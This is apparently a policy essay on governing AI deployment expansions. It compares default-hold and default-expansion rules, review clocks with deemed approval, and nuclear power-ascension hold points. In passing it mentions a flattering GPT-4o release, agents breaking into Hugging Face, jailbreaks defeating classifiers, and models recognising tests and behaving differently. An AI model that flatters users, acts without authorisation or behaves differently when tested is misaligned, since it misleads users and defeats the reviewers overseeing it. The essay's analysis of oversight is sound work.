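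A decision-maker acting on a single best estimate of p wouldn't need a default. In practice, the developer may in good faith estimate 0.2% and the reviewer 2%, and someone has to decide which estimate to act on. If p is really 0.2%, holding gives up about 0.6 units on average, while if it is 2%, expanding loses about 3, so the imbalance favours holding. If rollback limits H to 20, the whole range lies below the break-even point of 4.8%, and the expansion should go ahead under either default.

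### What a hold has to buy

Suppose p is 0.3%. This is below the line, so expanding now gains about 0.4 units on average. Waiting a month would reduce the benefit by a tenth. If a test during that month would show for certain whether the expansion is safe, waiting is worth about 0.9 units, because the developer can cancel an unsafe expansion. If the developer learns nothing during the month, waiting is worth only 0.3 units, because the developer faces the same choice with less to gain.

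Economists call the gain from such a wait quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and traces the idea to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how it relates to newer work on investment, in which waiting also has value because it resolves uncertainty.

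There is an exception when other people can use the time to reduce the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that scaling up slowly also gives time for safety research and new institutions. If defenders patched enough systems in a month to halve H, waiting would be worth about 0.6 in the example even if nobody learned anything.

Anyone who imposes a hold should therefore name the test or repair it is for. If p is above the threshold and neither is under way, they should refuse the expansion rather than hold it, because the evidence will be the same next month.

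### The case for holding

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments took a default-hold position on development, saying that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". For release, *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that government approval deserves serious consideration, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how such a system could draw on the agencies that approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The company would have to demonstrate safety before release. The basic argument for prevention, made by Anderljung and colleagues, is that ordinary enforcement penalises a developer only after the fact. By then, a fine can't recall published weights or reverse an attack on a hospital.

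The argument from irreversibility is stronger when harms are rare and extreme. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, observes that people then grow steadily more optimistic as long as no disaster occurs. A developer that expands after every month without a disaster will therefore be most confident just before the first one.

The other argument for a default-hold rule is that the developer holds the evidence. If an expansion goes ahead unless someone else proves a danger, a test that the developer never runs cannot count against the expansion. Under a default-hold rule, missing evidence holds up the expansion, so the developer, who is best able to gather that evidence, has a reason to do so.

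Defenders of default-expansion can reply that a duty to disclose would solve this problem without giving the reviewer a veto whenever the evidence is unclear. That duty works for results the developer already has. The rule would have to name any tests the developer would rather not run, and nobody can name them all in advance. Defenders can also reply that most expansions of a hosted model are reversible, so an argument based on published weights or pandemics proves little about a new subscription tier. This is right for faults that show up quickly, but much less so for hidden misuse.

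One practical objection to a default-hold rule is that reviewers need standards to apply. *Certified Safe* concedes that approval would need significant groundwork before it could be effective. Anderljung and colleagues warn that premature rules could lock in poor standards, and that regulators without enough expertise could come to depend on the companies. Until the standards exist, a default-hold rule could leave reviewers to either decide on instinct or hold an expansion indefinitely.

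Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 letter was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote that in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their claim about harm now looks less secure.

### The case for expanding

The best-developed case against default-hold rules comes from critics of drug regulation. Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution argues in NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* that approving a harmful drug and withholding a good one both hurt the public, but officials are punished mainly for the harmful approval. It brings press attacks and congressional investigations, while hardly anyone notices a good drug that never arrived. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said in 1974 that he could not find one case in the agency's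 history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug.

Delays in AI also have hidden victims. If a clinic loses its records through a flaw the model would have found, it will blame the attacker, not the reviewer who held the model back. AI companies may not complain about delays either. According to a Cato Institute article, drug makers hesitate to antagonise the FDA by protesting about delays, and OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 although Altman disliked it.

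The break-even rule shows how much these incentives matter. With B = 1 and H = 200, the correct threshold is a 0.5% probability of harm. A reviewer who takes all the blame for harm but gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit would set the threshold at 0.05% and wrongly block expansions between 0.05% and 0.5%. A developer that collects the whole benefit but bears a tenth of the harm would set it at 4.8% and wrongly approve expansions between 0.5% and 4.8%. The FDA's critics describe the first error and Guerreiro and colleagues the second, and both can be right. The criticism that officials are too cautious is therefore a poor argument for leaving the decision to the developer.

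Reviewers can also lean toward approval. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power, said in ProPublica's *FDA repays industry by rushing risky drugs to market* that the agency had acquired "a built-in fear of over-regulation". Decades of criticism and pressure from industry can shift an agency's bias, and large AI companies can apply a lot of pressure.

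The FDA's critics also claim that harmful approvals are self-correcting. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that a bad drug's victims can be identified, which exposes the mistake, while nobody can identify the victims of a delay. This argument applies to some AI failures, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, which users noticed within days. It fails for much misuse, where the victims of expansion are as hard to identify as the victims of delay. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, may never learn whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

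University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people can learn about a harm only through real use, they learn nothing by delaying. Faster adoption would then let them get the benefits and see the warnings sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if it is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, gives disruption to education as an example of a harm that is hard to assess in a laboratory.

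Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that adoption should start slowly and speed up later, mainly because in their model society learns about the risks over time regardless of how widely people use the technology. The disagreement is therefore largely about where the information comes from, which varies by harm. For example, outside testers can find a weak classifier by attacking the safeguards for a month before public release, but laboratory tests can't show how an AI tutor affects a school over three years.

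Even when a developer can learn what it needs only from real use, it rarely has to admit everyone at once. Gans's argument supports a larger and more representative trial at least as well as it does a full release.

### A cap that rises

Koh and Sanguanmoo's own proposal combines the two defaults. A regulator caps how far a technology may scale in each period and raises the cap as evidence arrives. The developer may expand freely up to the cap, but the default beyond it is to hold. For the email agent, the cap might be 100,000 users in spring and a million in summer.

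The regulator doesn't need to know everything the developer knows. In the model, the developer gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. If such a developer chooses to stay below the cap, it has reason to expect bad news, and its caution also serves society. The economists prove that a well-chosen cap gives the best worst-case outcome, and that a regulator would have no reason to abandon it later.

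The proof assumes that nobody can reverse the scaling, which is too pessimistic for a hosted model. The paper doesn't specify where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. But a cap on users would apply even if only the number of users grew, a case that the large American developers' frameworks don't clearly cover.

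## Review clocks and approval by silence

A default-hold rule can leave a developer waiting for a reviewer who never answers, and under a default-expansion rule an objector needs to know how long they have to object. A review clock addresses both problems by setting a fixed period within which a reviewer must act. Its effect depends mostly on what happens when the period ends. If silence counts as a yes, lawyers call the result deemed approval.

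### How existing clocks work

Regulators in other fields have tried most of the possible arrangements.

| Clock | What starts it | What pauses or extends it | If it runs out without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US trial of a new drug, 30 days | The FDA receives the application | The FDA can impose a hold | The trial may begin |
| US merger, usually 30 days | The companies file the required forms | A demand for more documents | The companies may merge, but the government can still sue |
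| New US chemical before 2016, 90 days | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives a notice | The EPA could add up to 90 days | The company could start production |
| New US chemical since 2016, 90 days | The same | The same | The company keeps waiting and gets its fee back |
| New equipment on an existing US wireless site, 60 days | The company applies | A written list of missing documents | The law treats the request as granted |
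| Service business under the EU Services Directive, period set by each country | The authority has the complete file | One extension, with reasons | Approval, unless national law justifiably provides otherwise |
| Sale of a new US drug, 6 or 10 months | The FDA accepts the application for review | Major new data, usually for three months | Nothing, so the drug stays off the market |

A company may begin a drug trial 30 days after sending the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plan, unless the FDA imposes a hold. The FDA can impose one if the application contains too little information to judge. After that, silence no longer counts as permission, and the trial can't proceed until the agency says so. The first trial is small, usually a few dozen people under close observation, and selling the drug to the public requires express approval.

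When the merger review period ends, the companies may close their deal, but the government may still challenge it. In August 2021 the Federal Trade Commission had more filings than it could investigate in time, so it began warning companies by letter that its investigation was still open and that they would merge at their own risk.

The Toxic Substances Control Act is the nearest thing to an experiment on approval by silence, because Congress kept the 90-day deadline but ended approval by default. Under the original 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA did nothing within 90 days. Since 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical, for example that it is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", before production can start. It has missed the deadline in most of its reviews since then. The amendment also gave the EPA more work per chemical, so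 the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a deadline without deemed approval may not produce a decision on time. Refunding fees for late reviews is also an odd penalty, because it takes money from an office that is probably late for lack of staff.

Laws that allow approval by silence tend to limit what can be approved that way. The wireless rule covers adding or replacing equipment at an existing site, and only if the site's dimensions don't change substantially. For many other wireless projects, if the deadline passes without a decision, the company can sue but doesn't automatically get a permit. The EU Services Directive makes approval by silence the default for businesses that need a permit, but a country can choose a different rule for an overriding reason of public interest, such as protecting third parties.

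The FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications to sell drugs within its target times, though no law requires it to meet them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It usually succeeds. AgencyIQ's *CDER's latest novel drug approvals report* says the FDA's drug centre met every target date for novel drugs in 2013, 2017, 2018 and 2020. That record is a little flattering because it counts only approved drugs. *Still on deck for FDA action, developers continue to wait beyond PDUFAs* (Carey, 2021) noted that the centre had met the dates for all 53 novel drugs it approved in 2020, while the developers of at least eight other drugs were still waiting past theirs.

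### Drugs approved just before the deadline

These target dates come from a bargain that Congress made in 1992. Drug companies would pay fees for the FDA to hire reviewers, and the FDA would work faster. If it missed its targets too often, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied whether the deadlines also made the FDA's decisions worse. In March 2008, he and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal or a new "black-box" warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label.

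The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The gap remained, but it is based on roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few would change it noticeably.

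A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by examining the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, an undecided drug was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no sixth-month surge before the deadlines existed. The fall after the deadline makes sense, because a late decision no longer counts towards the FDA's target, while a decision on the next application still can.

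The researchers then compared the safety records of 337 drugs. They counted a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the deadline month or the month before, and they adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and its priority status. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply wide 95% confidence intervals, of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. Their dosage forms disappeared from the market somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

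In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review, which is one way this could happen. The label tells doctors the dose and who shouldn't take the drug, so a sound approval can still cause harm if the conditions attached to it are careless. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisers less often once it had deadlines. The evidence that it skipped them specifically for drugs near their deadlines was weaker, and statistically significant in only one of two models.

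The main dispute is whether the deadline causes the safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 results and reported clear data errors and obvious omitted confounders. After correcting both, they found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study, so the agency's critics will discount this somewhat, but the underlying objection is reasonable. Easy drugs get approved early, while difficult ones may take until the deadline and cause more trouble later, however long the review lasts.

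One feature of the 2012 study counts against that explanation. Its comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and those should be the most difficult of all. (They may also have had another round of testing, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

Later evidence is mixed but leans towards a real association between near-deadline approval and safety problems. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported that Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted 123 safety events over a median of 11.7 years. Healio (2017) reported that 23.6% of the drugs were approved near the deadline. These had 1.9 times the rate of safety events, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 3.1. The effect is smaller than Carpenter's, and Downing's study counted milder events such as safety communications. Downing's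 team also found fewer events among drugs with the shortest reviews, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem, though this could also be because easy drugs finish early.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this difficulty by looking at dates with no legal meaning. In a dataset covering the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported deaths, hospitalisations and other adverse effects, though they didn't appear to be more novel or complex than other drugs. December surges were larger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs before then,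 and the drugs approved in those surges had even worse safety outcomes.

The researchers interpret this as desk-clearing, and roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They say they can't tell whether patients are worse off overall, because they didn't measure how many people benefited from getting the drugs sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a rushed approval could even be an improvement, but that wouldn't justify relaxing the standard only for drugs reviewed in December.

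The studies make it very likely that deadlines cause decisions to bunch together, and fairly likely that some of the bunched decisions are worse, though the size of this second effect is uncertain. In the reviews studied, missing a deadline never meant that the drug was approved, so a reviewer who ran out of time could decide late. Under deemed approval, where a missed deadline counts as approval, that reviewer would have to approve or refuse in time, or lose control of the decision.

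### How both sides game a clock

An applicant can start the clock early by submitting an application with little data, then add the difficult data near the end of the review. The usual defence is to extend the review when major new material arrives. According to AgencyIQ, the FDA can extend a drug's target date only once per review cycle, and it can also do so if the company does not properly list the factories inspectors need to visit. An applicant can also file when the reviewer is busiest. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drug companies time their applications to get a lax December review. But a drug application takes years to prepare, and an AI company can choose its launch date much more freely.

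The easiest way for a reviewer to delay a deadline is to call the file incomplete or ask a new question on the last day. The wireless rules make this hard by giving a local authority 30 days to list in writing everything that is missing and barring it from adding items in later notices. Under the EU Services Directive, an authority that needs more time must say so and explain why before the original period ends.

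Extending a review can also help the applicant. In January 2021 the FDA extended its review of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, by three months. Citeline's *Watching The Review Clock* reports that analysts took this as mildly good news because the agency could have sent a rejection letter instead. The FDA approved the drug on the new target date, although its outside advisers had opposed approval.

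When a law forbids extensions, the company and the regulator may agree to restart the clock. A company planning a merger can withdraw its filing and refile within two business days without paying again, which gives the government another 30 days. Companies do this willingly because the government would otherwise often demand documents that take months to produce. Chemical companies often agree to suspend the EPA's clock for a similar reason.

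Under the Clean Water Act, a state loses its say over a federally licensed dam if it doesn't act on a request for certification within a year. For more than a decade, the owner of several dams on the Klamath River withdrew and resubmitted the same request every year so that California and Oregon never ran out of time. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the states had lost their say by going along with this. The owner and the states had both wanted the delay, but the Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream and had no part in the arrangement, objected.

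A reviewer who can't get more time may issue a protective refusal, which rejects the application because the review is unfinished. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the FDA's reputation than a bad approval. If reviewers do this routinely under a deemed-approval rule, unfinished reviews will end in refusal just before the deadline instead of approval by default, and the office's statistics will still show every deadline as met.

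### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

The order leaves most questions about these review clocks unanswered. In the White House text, the government's access period is counted back from a release date the developer chooses, and it has no minimum length. A developer could hand over its model three days before release and still comply with the wording.

The order also doesn't specify who decides whether the government has what it needs. For instance, access to a model without its final classifiers would let officials measure its hacking skill but not test its safeguards. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the developer retrains the model on day 20, after officials have spent most of their time testing a version nobody will release.

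When the 30 days end, nothing in the order follows. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the period as a maximum window for access, and notes that a model need not stay unreleased because evaluators haven't finished. That makes it look like deemed approval, but the developer doesn't get the security of an approval either, as Anthropic learned with Fable 5. (The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps.)

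The length of the review window got more attention than its consequences. Some in the industry wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. For a developer that can release whenever it likes, the difference between 14 and 30 days is mainly a matter of courtesy, but it would matter a great deal if silence legally counted as approval.

Companies would probably also face strong pressure to withdraw and refile. A company under the kind of pressure OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6 would very likely agree if officials asked it to restart a 30-day clock, and the resubmission would then appear as voluntary in the published record.

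### What silence should mean

As an invented example, suppose a small government office can properly examine one expansion a month, but developers file three a month, each with a 30-day clock. Over a year, the office examines 12 of the 36 filings and catches any unsafe ones among them, but the clock runs out on the other 24.

If 1 filing in 50 is unsafe, deemed approval of the 24 filings left unexamined each year lets through about one unsafe expansion every two years. Deemed refusal blocks that expansion, but also about 47 safe ones.

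Whether silence should mean approval or refusal depends on how much harm an unsafe expansion would do, as the break-even rule would suggest. If a safe expansion is worth 1 unit and an unsafe one does 200 units of harm, treating silence as approval causes about 96 units of harm a year and brings about 24 units of benefit, so silence should mean refusal. If a quick rollback limits the harm from an unsafe expansion to 20 units, the yearly harm falls to about 10 units, and silence should mean approval.

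However, the office would choose its 12 filings by apparent risk. If a quick look lets it pick the most dangerous ones, so that only 1 in 500 of the rest is unsafe, deemed approval gives the better result even when the harm is 200. But the developer writes the file that the office skims, and has little reason to make the danger of an expansion obvious.

Deemed refusal does more commercial harm to AI models than to medicines because models are replaced sooner. A month's wait uses up less than 1% of the remaining patent protection on a drug with 12 years left, but a quarter of the commercial life of a model replaced after four months. If the refused developers all refile, the queue grows by two a month, and after six months a new filing has a year's work ahead of it. The office would then be examining models that are no longer sold. It could review the newest filings first, but then an older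 model still in wide use might never be reviewed.

Developers would also look for ways around a permanent refusal, and might describe a new model as an update or bundle several expansions into one filing. Under deemed approval, they would instead file many small expansions separately so that the review clock runs out on most of them.

Whether silence counts as approval also affects who wants the reviewing office to have more staff. Drug companies agreed to pay fees in 1992 because the FDA's silence kept their products off the market. By 2008 those fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency expected to spend on reviewing new drugs that year. A company has much less reason to pay for reviewers if its product goes on sale when they are too busy to review it. This is a serious argument against deemed approval that doesn't show up when comparing single decisions. However, the fees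 also gave force to the FDA's deadlines, which may have led to rushed approvals.

Whether silence counts as approval should depend on the expansion. For a modest, easily reversed step, such as admitting another 50,000 users to a hosted model with its safeguards on, silence after 30 days could reasonably mean approval. Publishing weights or removing guardrails for a new group should require explicit approval, however long that takes. As with drug trials, a specific finding of danger should put an expansion on hold until the reviewer clears it.

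The review clock should start when the reviewer has the developer's test results and working access to the version that the next users will get. The reviewer could have three days to list what is missing, and could add to the list later only in response to test findings. A material change to the model would restart the clock. A reviewer who has not finished a test could take one two-week extension, with published reasons, instead of refusing approval as a precaution.

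Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs approved in busy periods, some of which would be reviewed again before the final go-ahead. An office reviewing AI deployments could do something similar after release, because a developer can return a hosted model to its earlier stage. Within a month, the office could re-examine every expansion that was approved by silence or in the last two days of its review clock. These second reviews would also show how many of the expansions the office would have refused with more time.

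## Nuclear startup testing and power ascension as a model

A new nuclear reactor takes months to reach full power. Its operator raises the power in steps, and at each step compares instrument readings with predictions. The industry calls this power ascension. Some steps are hold points, which the operator may not pass without approval from a named person or body.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.68, describes the tests the agency considers sufficient. An operator may use other methods if it can justify them.

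### From the first fuel to full power

Before loading fuel, staff typically spend at least nine months testing the pumps, valves, alarms and backup power. They then spend at least another three months on tests with fuel. Under the guide, the startup tests should follow an order in which the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

The crew then loads the fuel in bundles called assemblies. The main danger is starting a chain reaction by accident. If each neutron in the core gives rise to k new ones on average, a single neutron from an outside source leads to a total of

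1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The reactor becomes critical, meaning the reaction sustains itself, when k reaches 1. As k rises towards 1, detectors count more and more neutrons, so the crew plots the starting count divided by the current count, which falls towards zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this ratio is 0.8 after 40 assemblies and 0.6 after 80. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 200 assemblies, so a core that holds only 157 should stay below criticality even when full. The crew expects a ratio of 0.5 after 100 assemblies. If it gets 0.3 instead, a line through the last two points reaches zero at 120, and the crew must stop and find out why. Real curves are less straight. Under the guide, the crew also stops if a detector fails or it loses contact with the control room.

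Before the first criticality, staff predict the position of the control rods, which absorb neutrons, at which it will occur, and write down what they will do if the prediction is wrong. They raise the reaction rate slowly, by less than tenfold per minute, and set the automatic shutdown to trigger at a small fraction of full power. They then run tests at low power, normally below 5% of full power, to measure how strongly the control rods slow the reaction, look for misplaced fuel and survey the radiation.

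The major tests take place at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of full power. At each level, staff measure the heat output and the distribution of neutrons, and check for leaks, vibration and unexpected radioactivity. They also disturb the plant on purpose. At 50%, for example, they push one control rod all the way in and check that the core responds as predicted. At 100%, they disconnect the whole electrical load at once.

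A reactor passes a test if the result meets criteria that staff wrote beforehand, with an allowance for measurement error. Predictions for power ascension tests must use the values engineers expect, not the pessimistic ones they use to analyse accidents. This makes the tests harder to pass, because a reactor can easily do better than a pessimistic prediction even if the engineers have misunderstood how it behaves. The operator may accept equipment that misses a prediction, but must justify the decision in its startup report.

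Before raising the power again, staff review the results, project the safety margins at the next power level and get management's approval. They also reset the automatic shutdown to trigger no more than 20% beyond that level, so that the reactor shuts itself down if someone raises the power too far by mistake.

### Who released each step at Vogtle

Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was one of the first reactors built from scratch in the United States in more than three decades. In August 2022 the NRC issued a "103(g) finding", named after a paragraph in its rules, that cleared the operator, Southern Nuclear, to load fuel and begin the startup sequence (Daily Energy Insider, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission finding clears Georgia's Vogtle Unit 3 for startup*). The finding followed a review of documents on hundreds of inspections, tests and analyses that the licence required.

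Nuclear News' *Vogtle-3 fuel load has begun* (2022) reports that fuel loading was announced on 14 October. The reactor first went critical on 6 March 2023 and began supplying the grid on 1 April. S&P Global reported that it reached 90% power on 23 May, with about ten tests left before full power. It reached 100% by the end of the month, though World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 reaches full power* noted that it needed more tests. Commercial operation began on 31 July.

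The NRC did not have to approve each of these steps. Its guide calls for hold points at about 25%, 50% and 75% power for reactors of Vogtle's type, but the operator's staff release them. The NRC receives the test procedures about 60 days in advance, and its examination of them "does not constitute approval". Its inspectors watch parts of some tests and independently check selected results. According to the NRC, they review at least four startup test procedures for reactors of Vogtle's design and look for signs that the operator's management has approved them.

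The 103(g) finding therefore came before the most demanding tests, some of which are possible only with fuel in the reactor. Southern also had a strong reason to move quickly, because it couldn't start recovering the project's costs from customers until commercial operation began. By then the expected cost of the two new reactors exceeded $30 billion.

An AI developer that approves its own expansions has much the same conflict of interest as Southern. But Southern's licence contained detailed criteria, inspectors could watch the tests, and a regulator could order a shutdown. An AI developer that copied only the internal hold points would be doing little more than most large developers already say they do.

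### Named officials in Canada and selective consent in Britain

In Canada the regulator keeps more of the later decisions. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), in *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments*, lists four steps that a rebuilt reactor cannot take without its approval: loading fuel, leaving the guaranteed shutdown state (in which the reactor can't start), exceeding 1% of full power, and exceeding 35%. For the Darlington plant in Ontario, the commission has given these decisions to one official, its chief regulatory operations officer, Ramzi Jammal.

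Darlington's Unit 4 was the last of the plant's four reactors to be rebuilt. *Darlington NGS* (2025), a CNSC letter dated 28 August, answered the operator's request to load fuel. In January 2026 the CNSC answered its request to leave guaranteed shutdown. On 4 March the operator asked to exceed 35% of full power. Jammal (2026) consented in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4* three days later, on a Saturday, the same date as his staff's assessment.

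Outside approval can therefore be quick, but this case had unusual advantages. The CNSC and the operator had agreed in advance which documents each hold point required and when they were due. CNSC staff had followed the work and had already gone through the same process for the plant's three other reactors. A reviewer assessing a new kind of AI model would probably need more than three days.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can choose which steps need its consent. Under the licence condition quoted in *LC21*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, the operator divides the testing of a new plant into stages and, where ONR specifies, needs its consent to move from one stage to the next. ONR can also use a company's own hold point. At Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset, the company needed ONR's consent before installing the first reactor vessel. The company's hold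 point 2.2.11 prevented the vessel from being moved out of its on-site store, according to ONR (2025).

A hold point needs a precise boundary. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024) describes an "Early Commissioning Hold Point" that applied to testing an electrical transformer. The company planned to test a crane, a temporary control room and some electrical boards before reaching it. That may be sensible, but a similar gap in an AI deployment could let a developer release a model to its first 50,000 users before reaching the hold point, by calling the release a trial.

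### Raising the power at Grand Gulf

Operators also use power ascension when they raise the output of an existing reactor. In July 2012 the NRC allowed Grand Gulf, a plant in Mississippi, to raise its heat output from 3,898 to 4,408 megawatts. The extra steam could shake the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam, until it cracked. The NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station, Unit 1* (2012) therefore added a licence condition about vibration.

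The operator had to send the NRC a test plan at least ten days before startup. The plan gave the predicted stresses on the dryer and a limit for every sensor. Some sensors measured strain (how far the metal stretches) and others measured acceleration. The operator then raised the power in steps of about 102 megawatts.

| Power, in megawatts of heat | What the operator had to do | What the NRC received |
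|---|---|---|
| Up to 3,898 | Measure at three or more levels and compare with the predictions | A full comparison, with up to 240 hours to raise questions |
| About 4,000 | Hold steady, measure, compare and project the next step | No report required |
| About 4,102 | The same | A summary, with up to 96 hours to review it |
| About 4,204 | The same | No report required |
| About 4,306 | The same | A summary, with up to 96 hours to review it |
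| 4,408 | Measure and compare again | A summary, then a full stress report within 90 days |

If a reading exceeded the most serious limit, the operator had to reduce power to a level at which the reading was back within it. Before raising power again, the operator had to explain the discrepancy, show that the dryer was still sound and give the NRC up to 96 hours to review the explanation. After the plant reached full power, the operator had to inspect the dryer at the next two scheduled refuelling outages. The operator could revise its test plan, but it needed the NRC's approval to make the key parts less restrictive.

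Under the condition, the operator could go above 3,898 megawatts if the NRC asked no questions within 240 hours. Two safeguards limited the risk of this approval by silence. The operator first had to compare its readings with written limits, and the next step was small and reversible. Approval by silence would be much riskier if the reviewer were the only check.

Vermont Yankee, a smaller plant, had to interrupt a similar power increase in 2006. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC had approved an increase of about 20% in small increments while its staff monitored the process. After the first 5%, instruments picked up unusual vibrations. The operator spent four weeks on repairs and tests, concluded that the steam dryer would not suffer damage and raised the power by another 5%, according to *Yankee power boost hits the skids* (2006), an article in the student newspaper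 The Middlebury Campus. Critics took the vibrations as proof that the plant was too old for the increase. The incident supports their view that the operator's predictions were imperfect, but it also supports raising power in steps, since the problem appeared at 5% rather than at 20%.

The NRC now aims to review such increases faster. Its advance review took over 29 months for Vermont Yankee and about 22 for Grand Gulf. The NRC's *Power Uprate Review Readiness* gives a 12-month target, set in May 2024, for the largest increases. In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the agency to shorten its reviews further. NRC staff and the industry discussed ways to do this in December 2025, according to *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a paper by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. NRC staff have also decided to revise Regulatory Guide 1.68.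 If the advance review becomes shorter or less detailed, the measurements during power ascension will have to catch more of the mistakes.

### The same steps for an AI agent

Of the AI proposals discussed earlier, Koh and Sanguanmoo's rising cap on deployment comes closest to power ascension.

The developer of the email agent in the earlier examples wants to expand access from 20,000 business users to the public. This case shows how the parts of a reactor's startup would correspond to the parts of a model's expansion.

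| At the reactor | For the email agent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without fuel | Tests with invented mailboxes | Well, unless the agent recognises the test |
| Loading fuel | Connecting the first real mailboxes | Well |
| Power level | Number of sessions a month | Partly, because users differ |
| Predicted sensor reading | Predicted number of serious alerts | Well for ordinary use, badly for attacks |
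| Limit on strain | Limit on the rate of unauthorised actions | Badly, because nobody has agreed on a safe rate |
| Automatic shutdown just above the next level | A cap on the servers that blocks extra users | Well |
| 96 hours for the NRC | A review clock for an outside body | Well, if such a body exists |
| Return to lower power | Rollback to the earlier group of users | Partly, because some harm remains |
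| Inspections at refuelling outages | Fresh searches of the logs months later | Well, if the developer keeps the logs |

The cap may be the easiest part of the nuclear model to copy. When a product team announces a launch to 100,000 users, an engineer can set the servers to refuse any users beyond 120,000. Nobody could then expand the deployment tenfold by accident or without asking.

### Where the comparison fails

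One megawatt of reactor power is much like another, but users are not interchangeable. Adding 20,000 more vetted businesses resembles raising the power, whereas opening the agent to the public is more like changing the fuel, so measurements from earlier stages may no longer apply.

Test results are also less lasting for a model's safeguards than for a reactor, because attackers adapt. If the steam dryer at Grand Gulf vibrates within its limits at 4,102 megawatts, it will very probably do so again next week under the same conditions. A classifier that passes its tests can fail next week because someone has posted a new jailbreak. Unlike reactor components, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

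The limits at Grand Gulf came from an analysis of how much stress the dryer could take. Engineers can test metal in a laboratory until it cracks, then set the limit well below that point. No comparable experiment shows how many unauthorised actions society can tolerate from an email agent. Developers can choose a number, as in the model advancement rule, but the choice involves a value judgement as well as a measurement.

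AI deployments also grow much faster. Grand Gulf's first step above its old limit was an increase of about 2.6%. Expanding from 20,000 users to 10 million, a factor of 500, would take about 240 steps of that size. Doubling the number of users each time would take nine steps. With two weeks at each level, that would take about four months, which could be most of the model's commercial life.

Reactor steps aren't always small, though. In Canada, the regulator's last two hold points are at 1% and 35% of full power. The acceptable size of a step depends on how well the engineers can predict the reactor's behavior at the next level. An AI developer could justify a large step if the users, tools and safeguards stay the same, but would need a smaller one if any of these change.

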